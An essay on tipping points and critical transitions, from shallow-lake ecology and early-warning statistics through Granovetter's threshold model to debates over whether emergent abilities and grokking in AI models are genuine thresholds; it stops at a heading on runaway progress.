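# Tipping points and critical transitions as models of abrupt social change from AI

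## The theory up to 2009: how a gradual change can cause a sudden shift

A tipping point is a threshold past which self-reinforcing feedback drives a system into a different, persistent state. The idea has an exact mathematical definition, and its best-known examples come from ecology. Writers on AI have since applied it to sudden jumps in what AI models can do and to sudden disruption of society. Whether it fits these cases depends on what the original theory requires. That theory is usually introduced with the example of a shallow lake.

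Many shallow lakes start out clear, with plants covering the bottom. Farms and sewage works add phosphorus year after year, and for a long time the water hardly changes. Then it suddenly turns murky and the plants die. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) attributes the suddenness to the plants. They take up nutrients, hold the sediment down and shelter the water fleas that eat algae, which keeps the water clear enough for the plants to get the light they need. Without plants, the murky state also sustains itself, because fish eat the water fleas and stir up mud as they feed, and the murky water keeps new plants from growing. Both states are stable, meaning that after a small disturbance the lake returns to the state it was in. The nutrient level is the control parameter, the slowly changing outside condition that brings the lake to its threshold.

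Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands lost its plants in the late 1960s, when total phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and regained them only at levels below 0.10, as Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues (2007) found in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes from Eutrophication*. This gap is an example of hysteresis, in which conditions must be pushed back well past the tipping value before the old state returns. In 1979 the phosphorus load fell from more than 3 grams per square metre a year to about 1. Algae declined promptly, but the water stayed murky because wind and bottom-feeding bream kept stirring up the sediment. Clear water returned to the whole lake only in 1996, after commercial fishing had reduced the bream population. Ibelings and colleagues concede that field data alone could not formally demonstrate cause and effect, and the effects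 of fishing, flushing and a run of hard winters are hard to separate in the record of a single lake.

Positive feedback can produce two stable states only if it is strong enough. In the simplest lake model of Scheffer and colleagues, the nutrients suspended in algae, x, change at the rate a − bx + r·f(x). Here a is the inflow from outside, b is the rate at which the lake loses nutrients, and r·f(x) is recycling within the lake, which climbs steeply once x passes a certain level. Two stable states can exist only if the maximum of r·f′(x) exceeds b, meaning that recycling, at its steepest, rises faster with x than losses do. If recycling rises more gradually, the lake still has positive feedback but responds smoothly. For that reason, according to the 2001 review, neither a large observed shift nor a demonstrated feedback is enough to prove that a system has two stable states. The best cases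 combine repeated shifts, studies of the mechanism and a model that connects them.

The mathematics of sudden shifts predates its use in ecology. Henri Poincaré introduced the word "bifurcation" in 1885, according to a reference page at EPFL, the Swiss technical university. It refers to a small change in a parameter that makes a system behave in a qualitatively different way. René Thom's catastrophe theory dealt with sudden jumps under continuous change. *A New Way to apply Mathematics?* (Deakin, 2006) traces the theory to an attempt to describe how form develops out of a formless beginning. In the 1970s, ecologists took up the idea of several stable states, among them Holling, in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (1973), and Robert May. Beisner and colleagues (2003) credit May's 1977 paper with the question of how a changing environment affects the state of an ecosystem.

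Catastrophe theory also spread to the social sciences, where it drew criticism. Sussmann and Zahler (1978), in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, used a model of war as an example and argued that its catastrophes were "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist". The objection is good, and it applies to any later use of the theory's vocabulary. Drawing a folded curve through a sudden event doesn't explain the event unless someone has derived the fold from a mechanism.

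### A harvested population, worked through

An example that meets this objection comes from Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. It is an equation for a population that people harvest:

dX/dt = X(1 − X/K) − cX²/(X² + 1)

X is the population density and K, set here to 10, is the carrying capacity, the density at which an unharvested population stops growing. The first term is growth and the second is the harvest, which is small when animals are scarce and approaches a maximum of c when they are plentiful. The harvest rate c is the control parameter.

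The feedback comes from the harvest per animal, cX/(X² + 1). This rises as X falls, until X reaches 1, so a shrinking population loses a growing share of its animals. At c = 2.6, the harvest per animal rises from 0.5 at a density of 5 to 1.04 at a density of 2. Growth per animal, 1 − X/10, also rises as crowding eases, but only from 0.5 to 0.8.

The population stands still where growth equals harvest. Dividing both by X and solving for c gives

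c = (1 − X/10)(X² + 1)/X

Plotted with c on the horizontal axis and X on the vertical axis, this curve bends back on itself. The bends are where c stops changing with X, which happens when X³ − 5X² + 5 = 0. The two positive solutions, X ≈ 4.78 and X ≈ 1.14, correspond to harvest rates of about 2.604 and 1.787. Between those rates the population has three equilibria: a high stable state, a low stable state, and an unstable one in the middle, which the population leaves after any small disturbance. The unstable equilibrium separates the two basins of attraction, which are the ranges of starting density that lead to the high or the low state.

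Suppose c rises slowly. At c = 2, the high state is at 7.32 and the border is at 2.00. At c = 2.6, the high state has fallen to 5.00 and the border has risen to 4.56. At c ≈ 2.604, they meet at 4.78 and both vanish, which is called a fold bifurcation. Only the low state remains, so an imperceptible increase in harvesting makes the population fall from about 4.8 to about 0.44, a loss of nine tenths. An abrupt shift like this, from one regime to another as a system passes a threshold, is called a critical transition.

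Cutting the harvest rate c back to 2.5 does not reverse the collapse, because the low state still exists at that rate. The low state disappears only when c drops below about 1.79, and the population then climbs from 1.14 to about 7.7. Harvesters therefore have to cut their rate by nearly a third to undo a collapse that began at 2.60.

### Critical slowing down and the warning signals

The same equation explains why a collapse might announce itself. Write f(X) for the right-hand side, and let a small disturbance ε push the population off its equilibrium. Growth and harvest balance at the equilibrium, so to a first approximation dε/dt = λε, where λ is the slope of f at that point. The disturbance then changes in proportion to exp(λt), and it dies away if λ is negative. For the harvested population,

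λ = 1 − X/5 − 2cX/(X² + 1)²

λ is about −0.78 at c = 1, where the high state is 8.89, and about −0.038 at c = 2.6, where the high state is 5. A small disturbance shrinks by half in 0.9 time units in the first case and in 18 in the second, about twenty times as long. The slope λ is negative at the stable state and positive at the unstable one, so it must be zero at the fold, where the two states merge. This slowing of recovery as a system approaches a bifurcation is called critical slowing down.

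Nobody can give an ocean current a push and time its recovery. Weather and accident disturb most systems continually, though, and the slowing leaves a trace in the resulting fluctuations. Let yₙ be the distance from equilibrium at the nth observation, with a time Δt between observations and a fresh random shock of standard deviation σ each time. Then

yₙ₊₁ = a·yₙ + σεₙ, with a = exp(λΔt)

where εₙ is a random number from a standard normal distribution. Statisticians call this a first-order autoregressive model. The coefficient a is the correlation between one observation and the next, or autocorrelation. The variance V follows in one step. The new shock is independent of the past, so V = a²V + σ², and therefore V = σ²/(1 − a²). As λ approaches zero, a approaches one and V grows without limit. Rising autocorrelation and rising variance are the two main early-warning signals, statistics that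 theory expects to change before a critical transition.

With Δt = 1 and shocks of constant size, the harvested population gives these values:

| Harvest rate c | High state X | Border of its basin | λ | Autocorrelation a | Variance (in units of σ²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.89 | none | −0.78 | 0.46 | 1.27 |
| 2.0 | 7.32 | 2.00 | −0.47 | 0.62 | 1.63 |
| 2.5 | 5.84 | 3.69 | −0.19 | 0.83 | 3.13 |
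| 2.6 | 5.00 | 4.56 | −0.038 | 0.96 | 13.5 |

These values come from the equation. Scheffer and colleagues' caption gives harvest rates of 1 and 2.6, but the simulated populations they plotted hover around 7.7 and 5.85, which correspond to rates of about 1.8 and 2.5. The error does not affect the argument.

Variance rises a little more than tenfold over the whole range, but most of the increase comes at the end. It grows by less than a third while c doubles from 1 to 2, then more than quadruples between 2.5 and 2.6. Autocorrelation rises more evenly and would give an observer more warning. At c = 2.6 the border is only 0.44 below the high state, and shocks with σ = 0.1 already produce typical swings of 0.37. A noisy population would probably cross the border before it reached the fold, so an observer would not see the variance approach infinity.

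To measure the signals, an analyst removes the slow trend from a record and computes the statistics inside a sliding window. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues did this with a noisy version of the same population in *Methods for detecting early warnings of critical transitions in time series* (2012). They raised c from 1 to 2.677 over 1,000 steps, and the population collapsed at about step 970. Autocorrelation, computed in windows of 485 steps, rose almost in a straight line up to the collapse. These were ideal conditions, with a known fold, steady noise and hundreds of evenly spaced observations.

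Two further signals have other causes. As a system approaches a fold, the border moves closer to the stable state from one side. Change is slow near the border, so the system spends more time on that side and its fluctuations become lopsided. If the shocks are strong enough, the system may also flicker, jumping back and forth between the two states before it settles in the new one.

### Sudden changes without a fold

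A large, fast change in outside conditions can cause a sudden change in a record without a fold, even if the system responds almost in proportion to those conditions. Such a shift involves no threshold, and no slowing down precedes it.

A sudden drop in the population can also cause a shift. Suppose an epidemic cuts the harvested population from 7.32 to just under 2 while c stays at 2. The population is now below the border, so it declines further, to 0.68. At c = 1, it would recover from an epidemic of the same size because there is no low state. Ecologists, following Holling, define resilience as the largest disturbance that a system can absorb without moving to another state. A gradual rise in c reduces resilience while the population still looks healthy, so people tend to blame the epidemic for the collapse.

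A steep but reversible response is the case most easily confused with a fold. The harvest equation produces one at a smaller carrying capacity, such as K = 5, because its curve bends back only when K exceeds about 5.2. With K = 5 there is a single equilibrium for every harvest rate c, but it changes very fast around c = 1.5. Raising c by about a tenth, from 1.45 to 1.60, reduces the population from 2.5 to 1.0. A chart of that decline would look much like a collapse. But lowering c to 1.45 brings the population back to 2.5 along the same path, so there is no hysteresis and the change does not persist. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) later made persistence one of three requirements for a tipping point.

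### The claims of 2009 and the open questions

In 2001 Scheffer and four co-authors wrote that early-warning signals of catastrophic change were "difficult to obtain". Scheffer and a larger group were much more hopeful in a 2009 review, which argued that slowing down must occur in any continuous model that approaches a fold, whatever the model describes. An observer could therefore look for the signals in a brain, a fishery or a climate without understanding the mechanism well enough to calculate the threshold.

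At the time, the theory was better developed than the evidence for it. Controlled experiments with lasers and neurons had confirmed slowing down at bifurcations. Outside the laboratory, autocorrelation had risen before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, and the variance of the brain's electrical activity can rise minutes before an epileptic seizure. The climate result is suggestive, but researchers picked those eight records because a shift was known to follow, so we cannot tell from them how often autocorrelation rises without a shift. Researchers addressed that question only in later field tests.

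Financial markets gave the least encouraging results, and they are the example closest to a society whose members react to forecasts. Some market upheavals follow a rise in volatility, and others follow an unusual calm. When traders discover a predictive pattern, they profit from it, and their trading erases the pattern.

Scheffer and colleagues acknowledged that these signals can fail in several ways. A rare extreme event can tip a system that was not drifting towards a threshold, and no signal will precede it. Detecting a rise in autocorrelation may take a longer record than anyone has. Changes in the size of outside shocks over time can produce a false warning or hide a real one. Even a genuine trend shows only that the risk is increasing, not when the shift will happen, and the review leaves open whether the signal would come early enough to act on.

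It also notes that the same signals may precede thresholds that are not catastrophic, though in a weaker form. They need not be much weaker. In the harvest equation with K = 5, which has no fold, λ shrinks to about −0.019 near c = 1.51 and autocorrelation reaches 0.98. For the population with K = 10, autocorrelation is 0.96 on the brink of collapse, so an observer who knew only the autocorrelation could not tell which of the two populations would recover once harvesting eased.

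## From 2009 to 2026: testing the warning signals and narrowing the term

In 2008 ecologists began pushing a whole lake towards a sudden shift to see whether the warning signals would appear. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, used two neighbouring lakes. Largemouth bass dominated one, while the other held mostly small plankton-eating fish, with only 39 adult bass to prey on them. The team added 42 adult bass to the second lake, in three batches over two summers, and left the first alone as a reference. The bass bred, and by late August 2009 the second lake held about 1,300 young bass. A year later its small fish, its algae and the tiny animals that graze on the algae had all reached levels similar to those in the reference lake.

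The team sampled both lakes daily for three summers and computed the warning signals for algae over rolling 28-day windows. In the summer of 2009, the variance in the altered lake rose far above that in the reference lake. For about a month, autocorrelation was close to one and the rate of recovery was close to zero. The new food web was not complete until more than a year later.

This is the best positive result from the field. Weather cannot explain the difference because the reference lake had the same weather, and the team chose the experimental lake before anything had happened to it. But a single pair of lakes is not enough to estimate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate. The signals also appeared only after the food web had begun to change, though before the shift was complete. Carpenter and colleagues add that they do not know the mechanism and that they designed the experiment to have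 the best chance of detecting the signals.

Later experiments used fertiliser to cause algal blooms. *Early warnings of cyanobacterial blooms in lakes* reports six such trials, five of which produced blooms. At least one indicator gave warning in all but one instance. Requiring only one indicator is a lenient standard, because ten independent indicators with a false-alarm rate of 5% each would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* makes a stricter comparison, using data from several whole-lake experiments. Alarms from a rising standard deviation were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent in lakes approaching a bloom as in other lakes. Alarms from autocorrelation were no more frequent in lakes approaching a bloom than in other lakes for any variable, although autocorrelation is the steadier of the two signals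 in the harvest model.

### Nine lakes that nobody manipulated

Warning signals performed much worse in ordinary monitoring records. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, first checked which abrupt changes in plankton counts from nine lakes were critical transitions. A change counted only if it appeared as a break both over time and against environmental conditions, with two distinct clusters of values and some sign of hysteresis. The lakes had 18 plankton communities, one of plant plankton and one of animal plankton in each lake, and only four had a change that met these criteria.

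The team then ran the warning methods on 44 records that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not. The records covered 9 to 30 years, with a median of 17. The best family of methods classified 59% of cases correctly with monthly data and 71% with yearly data, but both estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance. The classic method, a sliding window over a single variable, classified only 29% of cases correctly with yearly data.

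Averages like these hide a trade-off between missed shifts and false alarms. The trade-off is clearest for EWSNet, a neural network trained on simulated transitions. The table compares its two versions (with and without data scaling) to the most consistent statistical indicator, which combines several plankton records into one measure.

| Method | Hits, monthly | False alarms, monthly | Hits, yearly | False alarms, yearly |
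|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWSNet, unscaled | 92% | 80% | 88% | 94% |
| EWSNet, scaled | 12% | 23% | 8% | 3% |
| Best combined indicator | 62% | 51% | 70% | 48% |

Despite the unscaled network's monthly hit rate of 92%, its alarms would give a lake manager almost no information. Applied to 44 records with a transition and 242 without, its monthly rates would produce about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones. An alarm would then be right 17% of the time, while 15% of all the records lead to a transition.

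O'Brien and colleagues call their sorting of the lakes a "best guess", because hysteresis can be seen only if conditions later ease. Some records may be in the wrong group. The team also tuned how they prepared the data to favour correct predictions in the lakes that did shift, so the hit rates are more likely to be too high than too low.

Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues (2022), in *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science*, describe ecology's dispute over tipping points as "locked-in", with promoters and critics drawing on evidence from different settings. The lake studies fit that description. Researchers found a warning signal when they deliberately and slowly pushed a lake toward a tipping point, sampled it daily and compared it with a reference lake. Decades of routine monitoring mostly showed no signal. Anyone who applies the method to a society has to rely on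 data like those from routine monitoring, and usually has fewer of them.

### Why the signals fail

Warning signals are hard to detect partly because short records give imprecise estimates of autocorrelation. The standard error of an estimated autocorrelation a from n observations is roughly √((1 − a²)/n). A window covering half of a 17-year record holds about eight yearly values, so the error is about 0.3. In the harvest model, autocorrelation rises by only 0.16 while the harvest rate doubles from 1 to 2. Reducing the error to 0.05, small enough to see that rise clearly, would take about 300 observations in each window.

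In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings measured how well rising variance distinguishes systems approaching a fold from stable ones. For each of three data sets, they fitted a model of a stable system and a model of a system approaching a fold, simulated 500 records from each model, and allowed a false-alarm rate of 5%. Rising variance detected 25% of the transitions for a simulated population, 5.0% for a laboratory population of water fleas and 5.4% for an Antarctic ice record. The last two rates are about what random alarms would achieve. A test that directly compared the two fitted models detected 61%, 34% and 100%, so the ice record contained information that the variance trend missed.

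Historical evidence for warning signals looks stronger than it is when researchers select cases because they ended in collapse. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated a population with two stable states and held all conditions constant, so it was not approaching a fold. Chance fluctuations still occasionally caused a collapse. They examined the period just before each of 266 such collapses and found that the usual signals, variance and autocorrelation, rose much more often than in runs chosen without regard to collapse.

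This is because a population can cross the border by chance only through a string of steps in the same direction. Such a string looks like high autocorrelation, and it raises the variance by taking the population far from its average. Anyone who searches history for collapses and then looks for signals before them will find some, even where nothing was slowing down. The fallacy in the title is to confuse the probability of a signal given a collapse with the probability of a collapse given a signal. The eight ancient climate shifts that encouraged researchers in 2009 are open to this objection.

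Chance collapses are an example of noise-induced tipping, in which random fluctuations carry a system over the border while its stable state remains intact. The average wait for such an event grows roughly as exp(ΔV/σ²), where ΔV measures how hard it is to climb from the stable state to the border and σ² is the strength of the noise. If the ratio is 10, doubling σ² halves it to 5 and shortens the wait by a factor of about 150. The recovery rate λ does not change, so there is no critical slowing down, but variance doubles because it is proportional to σ². An observer who took the higher variance as a sign of an approaching fold would correctly conclude that the risk had risen, but would probably choose the wrong remedy because the actual cause is stronger noise.

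Rate-induced tipping happens when conditions change so fast that the system lags behind its moving stable state. If the border between basins moves past the lagging system, the system ends up in the other basin, even though its original stable state never vanished. Again, λ need not approach zero. The harvested population cannot tip in this way. Even if the harvest rate jumps from 1 to 2.6, the population starts at 8.89, well above the new border at 4.56, and declines only to 5. As an example of rate-induced tipping, Abrams and colleagues describe ecosystems that might die back under a rapid rise in carbon dioxide but survive the same rise if it came slowly. They also mention technological disruption as another source of fast change.

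Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) review these results in *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*. They find the signals most reliable where a simple model with a fold describes the system well, where records are long and of high quality, and where noise, speed and sudden shocks can be ruled out as causes. The strongest evidence comes from shallow lakes, and little comes from coral reefs, where a single heatwave can cause the damage. In some models, variance and autocorrelation even fall before a shift, because the basin narrows instead of flattening. Most published tests are still retrospective.

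The review describes this as a clarification of the method's scope. It is also a large retreat from the hopes of 2009, because an observer must now identify the mechanism before relying on the signals.

### Crowds and committed minorities

Social scientists reached the idea of a threshold by a different route. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people who might riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. Suppose the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each value. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which leads the person with threshold 1 to join. With two people rioting, the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

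If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the instigator still breaks the window, but nobody has a threshold of 1, so the riot ends with one rioter. The average threshold rises from 49.50 to 49.51. A reporter would describe the original crowd as violent and the new one as peaceful with a single troublemaker. No survey of attitudes would detect the difference, and neither would a time series, because nothing in the crowd drifts or slows before the window breaks.

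This extreme sensitivity depends on the thresholds being perfectly evenly spaced, but the model also has a fold in less contrived cases. In one such case, the thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25, and their standard deviation is the control parameter. As the standard deviation rises to about 12.2, the number of rioters slowly increases to about 6. Just beyond that point, the small equilibrium vanishes and practically everyone joins. Reducing the standard deviation again does not end the riot, because with 100 people taking part, almost everyone's threshold is still met. The model therefore has feedback, a threshold and hysteresis, all derived from a stated mechanism.

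*From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) points out that Granovetter's model has the same structure as a physics model of a bundle of fibres under load, in which each fibre that breaks shifts its load to the rest. If all the fibres are equally strong, the bundle collapses without any preceding cascade. If their strengths vary very widely, damage accumulates gradually, with no single breaking point. The partial failures grow larger as collapse approaches only when the variation is intermediate. If crowds behave similarly, the amount of warning depends on how much people differ, which is hard to measure in advance.

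Damon Centola and colleagues tested a social threshold directly in *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (2018). They divided 194 people recruited online into ten groups. In each round, paired players each proposed a name for a pictured face and earned money if their names matched. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers' confederates began to insist on another. They converted the group when they made up about 25% or more of it, and smaller minorities failed.

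The 25% figure is specific to this game. In the model behind the experiment, the critical share depends on how many past rounds the players consider. The players also had no stake in either name beyond matching their partner, whereas people often defend real norms because they believe in them or profit from them. Showing that the change persists would require the new name to survive after the confederates left.

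Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli repeated the game with populations of language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2025). Baronchelli had also worked on the 2018 experiment. The models settled on shared names without central instruction, and committed minorities could overturn them. The critical share varied between models. It also varied with the name being displaced, because the populations favoured some names over others. A threshold measured in one population of models therefore does not reliably predict the threshold in another.

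Warning signals have had at least one respectable test in a social setting, described in a review by Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes. The setting was r/place, a shared online canvas on which Reddit users compete to place coloured pixels. Falmagne and colleagues trained a classifier on thousands of images there, many of which other users abruptly replaced. It detected half of the transitions within 20 minutes, with 3.6% false positives, and a version trained on the 2022 event still worked in 2023. This success depended on having thousands of comparable cases recorded pixel by pixel, whereas a country going through an economic upheaval provides only one case.

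### From neighbourhoods to the climate

The term comes from the study of segregation. In 1957 the political scientist Morton Grodzins wrote of a "tip point" in American neighbourhoods, the share of Black residents beyond which white residents would no longer stay. He described the feedback explicitly, with each departure raising that share and prompting more departures. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* (2000) applied the term to fashions, crime and much else, and defined it as "the moment of critical mass, the threshold, the boiling point". The comparison to boiling drops the requirement that the change be hard to reverse, since steam condenses again when it cools.

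Climate scientists took up the term in the same decade. In 2008 Timothy Lenton and colleagues introduced "tipping elements", large parts of the climate system that a small change in conditions can switch into a different state. Their definition covered both reversible and irreversible changes, and their list included Arctic summer sea ice. Activists and politicians then used "tipping point" for almost any climate danger, and some scholars used it for the rapid social changes they hoped would avert that danger. Krueger and colleagues found that writers now often use it interchangeably with "regime shift", "critical transition" and other terms. Physicists add to the confusion because many of the transitions they call critical are continuous, with no jump.

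Manjana Milkoreit criticized the use of the term for social change in *Social tipping points everywhere?* (2022). She argued that researchers who want fast change are prone to find tipping points wherever they look, and that the label can hide how little they know about the mechanism. Robert Kopp and colleagues went further in *"Tipping points" confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2025), arguing that the phrase covers too many different processes, and that deeply uncertain, abstract thresholds are a poor basis for policy goals and do little to move people to act. They also warned that the phrase leads people to mistake temperature targets, which governments chose, for properties of the climate.

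### The three-property test

Abrams and colleagues, including Milkoreit and Lenton, accept much of this criticism and try to keep the term useful by defining it more narrowly. In their definition, a tipping point must have self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence. If one of these is weak or missing, the change may still be important, but they would not call it a tipping point in the strict sense.

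They make the first requirement exact with the loop gain g, the further change that one unit of change causes after a full trip round the feedback loop:

Δx(t + 1) = g · Δx(t)

If g is below 1, each round adds less than the one before, and the total settles at 1/(1 − g) times the original change. If g is above 1, the change grows until something else stops it. In Granovetter's crowd, g is the number of people each additional rioter brings in. When the thresholds run evenly from 0 to 99, g is exactly 1, which is why changing one person's threshold can stop the riot.

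This requirement excludes even strong feedbacks, such as the one from Arctic sea ice. Abrams and colleagues cite an estimate that 1 °C of Arctic warming removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of ice, and that the darker water then adds 0.3 to 0.5 °C. That is a loop gain of 0.3 to 0.5, so the feedback turns 1 °C into between 1.4 and 2 °C, which is a serious amplification but not a runaway one. Eighteen years after the loss of sea ice appeared on the list of tipping elements, Abrams and colleagues say that it may lack both threshold behaviour and persistence.

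Abrams and colleagues answer the complaint that thresholds oversimplify by arguing that a threshold is rarely a single number. They say the Amazon rainforest might survive 50% deforestation under some combinations of temperature, rainfall, carbon dioxide and fire, and collapse at 20% under others, although people often give 40% as its tipping point. The threshold in the harvest model also depends on other conditions. If the carrying capacity falls from 10 to 8, the harvest rate that causes collapse falls from 2.60 to 2.13, so an unchanged rate of 2.3, which was safe before, would now cause collapse.

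This answer is correct, but a threshold that depends on five or six conditions is harder to locate. A claim about it is also harder to refute, because a defender can always say that some other condition had shifted. The answer does not address the objection by Kopp and colleagues that talk of tipping points does not help people to act.

Abrams and colleagues conclude that the adoption of smartphones was not a tipping point because it lacked a sharp threshold. It did have lock-in and network feedback, since each new user made the phones more useful to others. Under this test, a technology can spread quickly and become hard to give up without passing a tipping point.

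But they do not apply it consistently. Their table of examples lists electric cars as showing threshold behaviour because of an "S-curve", in which adoption starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. Any technology that spreads from users to non-users until the market is full can follow such a curve. In the standard logistic model, halving the rate of spread doubles the time the curve takes, and adoption still ends at the same level. To demonstrate a threshold, someone would have to show that a small difference in price, charging stations or some other condition separates markets where adoption takes off from markets where it stalls.

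## From 2022 to 2026: do AI capabilities cross thresholds?

The claim that AI models cross thresholds began with charts of test scores. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Small versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored close to zero. The score rose sharply only in a version with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), trained with about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Google's LaMDA showed the same pattern, but at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations.

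Wei and colleagues called this kind of change a "phase transition". It surprised people at the time. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected a flaw in its design. Google's PaLM had the same basic design but used about eight times as much computation, and it succeeded at the task.

Such abilities are routine for models in 2026, but it is still unclear whether something in the models changed abruptly or only their scores did.

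### How a score can jump when a model does not

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring produces the jumps. A language model writes in tokens, which are short pieces of text, and many tests give credit only if every token of the answer is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, an answer of L tokens is wholly right with probability pᴸ. For a 30-token answer:

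| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 3 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 0.3 | 74% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of perfect answers stays near zero and then rises sharply. Short tests exaggerate the effect. On a test of 200 questions, a model with p = 0.80 would score zero 78% of the time and appear to lack the ability.

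Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3 models. When they counted wrong tokens in the same sums, the jump became a gradual improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests, two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities. They also made a small image-processing network appear to gain an ability suddenly, just by choosing a measure with a sharp cutoff.

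Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that models were already assigning higher probability to the right answers while their scores were still flat. But they argued that a lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps.

A jump in the score can still matter. A program with one wrong token may not run, so its user cares about the right-hand column of the table. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability that looks sudden on a strict measure and gradual on a finer one should still count as emergent. The answer may not matter much to users, but it matters for the comparison with tipping points, because pᴸ has no feedback in it. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the score returns to 21% along the same curve. The harvested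 population with the smaller carrying capacity also changed steeply but reversibly.

### Jumps that survive a smoother measure

The best reply to the mirage argument is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), in which Du, Zeng and colleagues plot ability against training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. They trained more than 30 models, ranging from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same data. Models with the same loss performed alike, whatever their size. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (two broad examinations and two sets of mathematics problems), models scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

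The team then rescored the two examinations with continuous measures. The probability that the models gave to the correct option still began to rise only near a loss of 2.2. This is good evidence that strict scoring does not create every threshold, although the team did not repeat the check on the mathematics problems. Du and colleagues call the threshold a "tipping point", but they also write that performance "gradually climbs" once the loss has passed it. The curve bends where improvement starts but does not jump, and they identify no feedback that would drive further improvement from there.

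Later work has not settled the dispute. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) accepts that a sharp jump in a score proves little, but it uses continuous measurements of the model itself and still reports discontinuous behaviour. A textbook account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of new abilities as contested. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues argue that if an ability is emergent because it is unpredictable, a measure that makes it predictable removes the emergence. They do not tell researchers to avoid strict measures.

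The idea of a critical transition also fits any chart of model sizes poorly. Each point on the charts of Wei and colleagues is a different model, trained from scratch. No single system moves along the curve, so there is no earlier state to return to, and hysteresis has no meaning. The comparison with a lake makes more sense for one network followed through its training.

### Abrupt change during training

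In *Grokking* (2022), Alethea Power and colleagues trained small networks on arithmetic tables with some of the entries missing. In one run, the network got almost all the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but needed nearly a million steps to fill in the missing entries correctly. For most of that time, it seemed to have only memorised the examples. This late, sudden move from memorising to generalising is called grokking.

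In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a network that had learned to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours. The network represented numbers as angles and added them by rotation, so the team could measure how much of its performance came from rotation and how much from memory. The rotation method developed gradually while the network still scored poorly on unseen sums. Those scores jumped only later, as a penalty on large parameters removed the memorised answers, even though the change inside the network had been continuous.

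Grokking is also reversible. In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2023) took networks that had generalised and trained them further on much less data. Below a critical amount of data, the networks went back to memorising. Grokking therefore has a threshold, with the amount of data as the control parameter, but generalisation does not persist if that amount falls far enough. Establishing whether there is any hysteresis would require comparing the critical amounts when data is increased and when it is reduced.

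Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues (2024) explained another kind of sudden learning in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. They trained neural networks on an artificial language in which things have properties, and found that some abilities appeared abruptly. They compared this to percolation, the point at which scattered links join into one large cluster. Suppose there are n things and m properties, and a learner has seen each possible pair with probability q. Each thing is then linked to about mq properties, and each property to about nq other things. A cluster keeps growing if nmq² is above 1, so the threshold is q = 1/√(nm). With 100 things and 10,000 properties, the threshold is about 1,000 of the million possible pairs.

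This model avoids the old objection to catastrophe theory because it derives the threshold from a mechanism and predicts how the threshold moves when the language changes. But it has no fold, because the connected region is small just past the threshold and grows continuously, and removing links shrinks it along the same path.

Researchers have found some advance signs of these changes. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (Pascal Notsawo and colleagues, 2023) found that slow oscillations in the loss early in training predicted whether a network would later grok. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Charlie Snell and colleagues, 2024) finetuned language models on tasks where they still performed at chance. This moved the jump in performance to smaller models, and in some cases researchers could use it to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation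 would have the ability. Both methods need many comparable training runs. Neither detects critical slowing down, and nobody appears to have shown rising variance, rising autocorrelation or slower recovery before a large language model gained an ability.

### Runaway progress as a threshold

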